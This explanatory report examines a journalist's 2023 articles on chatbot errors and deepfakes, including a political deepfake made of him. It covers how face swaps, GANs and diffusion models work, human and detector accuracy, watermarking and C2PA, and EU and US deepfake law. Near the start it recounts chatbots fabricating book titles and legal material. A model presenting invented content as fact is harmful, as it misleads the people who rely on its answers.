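Rozsa's advice to search instead works best when a mistake has serious consequences and the right answer is easy to find. For example, local election offices publish voting deadlines and polling places for free, looking them up takes a couple of minutes, and a wrong answer can keep someone from voting. If a chatbot got one answer in ten wrong, and its errors were independent, a person who asked it three such questions would have a 27% chance of getting at least one wrong answer.

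Rozsa could have made a stronger case for searching by writing about errors, but neither his DeepSeek article nor his deepfake article covers chatbot fabrication or the use of chatbots in classrooms. Within months, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list that credited real authors with books they had never written, as Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) recounts. A search for each title would have exposed the problem before publication. Damien Charlotin, who keeps a database of legal decisions involving AI-fabricated material, recorded more than 30 in May 2025.

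Tim Sanders, an executive at the software marketplace G2, told Axios that chatbots could display a confidence level with each answer, but that their makers have little incentive to add this. "Accuracy costs money," he said. "Being helpful drives adoption." Without confidence levels, users have to work out which answers need checking, and the invented book titles looked just like real ones.

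## Deepfakes and Rozsa's own experience of one

Rozsa's article of 15 April 2023 is about AI video and people who use it to deceive deliberately, rather than chatbots and their errors. This report includes it because it explains generative AI to general readers, including what the technology could and couldn't yet do. Rozsa also had a personal reason to write it.

On 28 February 2023 Scott Adams, the cartoonist behind "Dilbert", tweeted a video in which Rozsa seemed to promote the great replacement theory, an antisemitic conspiracy theory about a Jewish plot against the white race. An anonymous person had made it with AI. Twitter eventually removed the video. Rozsa wrote in Salon's *Deepfake videos are so convincing — and so easy to make* that by then more than 50,000 of Adams's followers had seen it, and some of his own closest friends had at first thought it was real.

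This is Rozsa's own account, and he doesn't explain where the 50,000 figure came from. Twitter had started showing view counts under tweets a couple of months earlier. If he used that number, it includes repeat views and views by people who didn't follow Adams, and it doesn't measure how many viewers believed the video. The reaction of Rozsa's friends is better evidence of how convincing it was, because they knew his face, his voice and presumably his opinions.

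### What gave the video away

The fake Rozsa called a synagogue a "church." There was also a faint watermark in the corner from D-ID, a company whose software makes a photograph of a person appear to talk.

Rozsa suggested that the creator had left clues on purpose, as people do when they want to spread a deepfake without breaking the law. He gave no evidence for this. Video services often stamp their output automatically, and the word "church" could be a mistake by someone who knew little about Judaism.

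Rozsa never names the creator's method, but the watermark suggests it may have required only one picture of him. D-ID's main product needs no more than that, and a journalist's portrait is easy to find online.

### Three ways to make a deepfake

Siwei Lyu, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, described two methods of making deepfakes to Rozsa. In a face swap, the deepfaker puts the target's face onto someone else's body in an existing video. In lip-syncing, the deepfaker keeps a real video of the target but changes the mouth, and usually the voice, to fit new words. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, said deepfakers can also animate a still photograph or a human-looking avatar, which he called puppetry.

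The classic face swap uses a pair of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. Suppose the deepfaker wants to put Bob's face on Alice's body. The two autoencoders share one encoder, which learns to reduce any face to a short list of numbers describing its expression, angle and lighting. Each has its own decoder, which learns to rebuild only one person's face from those numbers. After training, the program encodes a frame of Alice and passes the numbers to Bob's decoder, which draws Bob with Alice's expression. The deepfaker then blends the new face into the frame and corrects the colours.

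Bob's decoder has to learn his face from many angles, which is why Lyu spoke of gathering thousands of images. Gregory told Rozsa that newer tools needed only one image or one short clip of audio. They need so little because they have already learned how faces move from many other people. Rozsa quotes both experts but doesn't explain that they are describing different generations of the technology, so a reader could easily conclude that people with few photos online are fairly safe from both.

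### Were GANs really the more advanced technology?

Rozsa wrote that full face swaps require generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN pairs a generator, which turns random numbers into an image, with a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. As training makes the discriminator better at telling real images from fake ones, it also makes the generator's fakes more convincing.

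GANs can sharpen a face swap, but the autoencoder method works without them, so it is too strong to say that deepfakes "require" GANs. The claim appears where Rozsa introduces a quotation from Gregory, so it could have come from either of them.

Rozsa made a larger mistake about text-to-image tools such as DALL-E and Midjourney. In a sentence he attributes to nobody, he wrote that they were "not as sophisticated as GAN" but could still trick people. By 2023 researchers had good reason to think the opposite. DALL-E 2, the version OpenAI then offered, was a diffusion model, a type that learns to remove noise from pictures. During training, the computer spoils each picture by a known amount:

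noisy picture = √a × original picture + √(1 − a) × random noise

The picture is unchanged when *a* is 1 and almost entirely noise when *a* is close to 0. The network takes the noisy picture as input and learns to predict the noise in it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise many times, with the user's text guiding each prediction.

Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI had compared the two approaches two years before Rozsa's article, in the paper *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. On a standard measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, where lower is better, their diffusion model scored 4.59 and the leading GAN scored 6.95. GANs were still faster because they produce a picture in a single pass.

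Rozsa may have meant only that text-to-image tools couldn't yet put a chosen person's face into a moving video. That was roughly true, but it is a difference in what the tools are for. He had also mentioned a fake of Pope Francis among the deepfakes alarming public figures. The famous one that spring, of the Pope in a white puffer coat, was made with Midjourney.

### How well people spot deepfakes now

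Gregory listed flaws that gave away deepfakes in 2023, such as distorted hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows, and warned that such clues "go away quickly". He said people had once believed that deepfakes didn't blink, but deepfakes now did. Realistic full-face deepfakes in complex scenes were still difficult to make, but he expected that to get easier too.

He was right on both counts. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) built a test from 271 real clips of a person speaking in public and 2,420 fakes made by seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. All seven could create a whole scene from a written description, and the clips each one made this way fooled viewers more than a fifth of the time. None of the fakes used the older method of altering a face in existing footage.

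The volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, each judged 30 five-second clips with the sound off. Half the clips were fake, and they came from DF26 and two collections that rely mainly on older kinds of face manipulation.

| Collection | Fakes called fake | Real clips called real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26 | 52.6% | 76.0% | 64.3% |
| CelebDF++ | 74.5% | 75.5% | 75.0% |
| DeepSpeak v2 | 69.8% | 72.8% | 71.3% |

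Shykula and colleagues describe 52.6% as near chance, which slightly understates the volunteers' ability. The volunteers called 24% of the real DF26 clips fake. If they couldn't tell the difference, they would have caught about 24% of the fakes too, but they caught more than twice that share.

But they caught only 25.2% of the fakes that one generator, LTX 2.3, made from a single starting picture, about what blind guessing would give. Anyone can download LTX 2.3, and it makes a clip in about three minutes on one data-centre GPU. The 25.2% figure is based on 107 answers, but it is the result closest to Rozsa's case if his deepfake began as a photograph.

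Muting the clips removed some useful evidence, such as an odd voice or lips that didn't match the words. But Rozsa's friends could hear the fake, and it still fooled some of them.

People don't seem to notice deepfakes unconsciously either. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake* (2026) describes an experiment that recorded viewers' brain activity and eye movements as they watched real videos, deepfakes and videos of celebrity look-alikes. The look-alikes produced clearly different responses. The difference between real videos and deepfakes was not statistically significant, though a small difference could still exist.

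### How well software spots them

Rozsa called online detection tools "notoriously unreliable", and that still holds for new kinds of video. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors trained on face manipulations collected in 2019. Each detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so random guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 94.3% on the CelebDF++ dataset but 49.8% on DF26, where the best of the nine scored 69.7%.

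Much of the trouble comes from old training data. When the researchers retrained one of the better detectors on clips from a single new generator, its score rose to at least 93% on three commercial generators it had never seen. But training it on a different generator lowered its average score, so new examples help only if they are the right ones. Detectors that work now may still fail on newer generators.

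The most durable advice in Rozsa's article came from the technology writer Shawn DuBravac, who told readers to find out where a video came from and whether other sources confirm it. These checks work however realistic the video looks, but they take time, and few people will do them for every clip they scroll past.

### Watermarks and provenance records

Gregory thought it wrong to expect viewers to "stare at the pixels". He wanted the companies that build AI tools and the platforms that spread their output to watermark AI content and keep the watermarks attached.

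Rozsa's deepfake shows why both halves of that proposal matter. D-ID's mark labeled the video as AI-made, but it was too faint for most viewers to notice, and it didn't stop the video from spreading on Twitter.

A machine-readable mark could let a platform detect deepfakes automatically. One kind is an invisible watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that software can find. The other is a provenance record, a signed note attached to the file that lists how it was made and edited. The main standard for these records is C2PA, from a coalition of technology and media companies. The signature reveals tampering, but anyone can remove the record, and many apps discard it when a user uploads a file. A watermark is harder to remove, though heavy editing can damage it.

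*What I See is What I Hear* (2026) points out that C2PA depends on adoption at every stage from camera to screen. Until most genuine videos carry a C2PA record, the lack of one is very weak evidence that a video is fake.

DuBravac expected video platforms to make users confirm that they had the right to use the footage they altered. Commercial services now set limits. For example, Shykula and colleagues made no official-statement clips with the four commercial generators because the platform's terms restricted such clips. But users can lie about having the rights to footage, and people who run a downloaded model don't have to confirm anything.

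### What European law requires

The European Union has turned much of Gregory's proposal into law. *Article 50* of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell viewers that it is artificial. Viewers must be able to see or hear this notice without special tools, so the machine-readable mark isn't enough.

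These duties began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) summarises its approach as several layers of marking. The law requires companies to make their marks work across different systems, but the shared technical standards for doing so are unfinished, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report published the day the grace period ended.

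The EU's AI Act would have done only part of what Rozsa needed. If a similar video appeared in the EU today, the software company would have to mark it as AI-generated, but the creator would probably have no duty to label it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the Act doesn't cover someone who makes deepfakes in a personal capacity and shares them on social media. Someone in Adams's position, who only passes on another person's video, isn't using the AI system.

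In its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2026) says platforms are "encouraged" to preserve the marks, which is weaker than the duty Gregory had in mind. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that AI-made content poses to elections and public debate. But that law targets widespread harm, so it may not cover a smear against one journalist.

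### What American law requires

Rozsa's article ends with Lyu's warning about deepfake pornography, which usually targets women. Lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic have acted most firmly against this abuse. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the limit for failing to mark AI-generated content.

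The Take It Down Act became US law in May 2025. It covers intimate images shared without consent, whether real or made with AI. Platforms must remove these images and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC, the federal consumer-protection agency, began enforcing that rule on 19 May 2026 and can seek $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026). People who post the images can face criminal penalties, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

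None of this would help someone in Rozsa's position, because the deepfake of him was political, not sexual. He could in principle sue its creator for defamation if he could identify them. Suing Adams would be harder, since a 1996 federal law known as Section 230 generally protects internet users who share content made by others.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress, comes closer. It would create the first federal right over AI replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and platforms would be liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that a bill to let people report deepfakes for removal, apparently the same one, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June. Some senators worried about free speech but thought they could resolve the problem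 before a full Senate vote.

Their worry has some basis, because a broad ban on fake likenesses could also prohibit satire. Minnesota's ban on "nudification" software has already drawn a similar objection. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block the law, and Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agreed that it was far too broad, even though he thinks people should shun such apps.

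Adams himself later became the subject of AI videos. He died on 13 January 2026, and Sommer (2026) reported in *Dilbert Creator's AI Resurrection Not So Comic for His Family* that clips of a convincing double began to appear online the following month, distressing his family.
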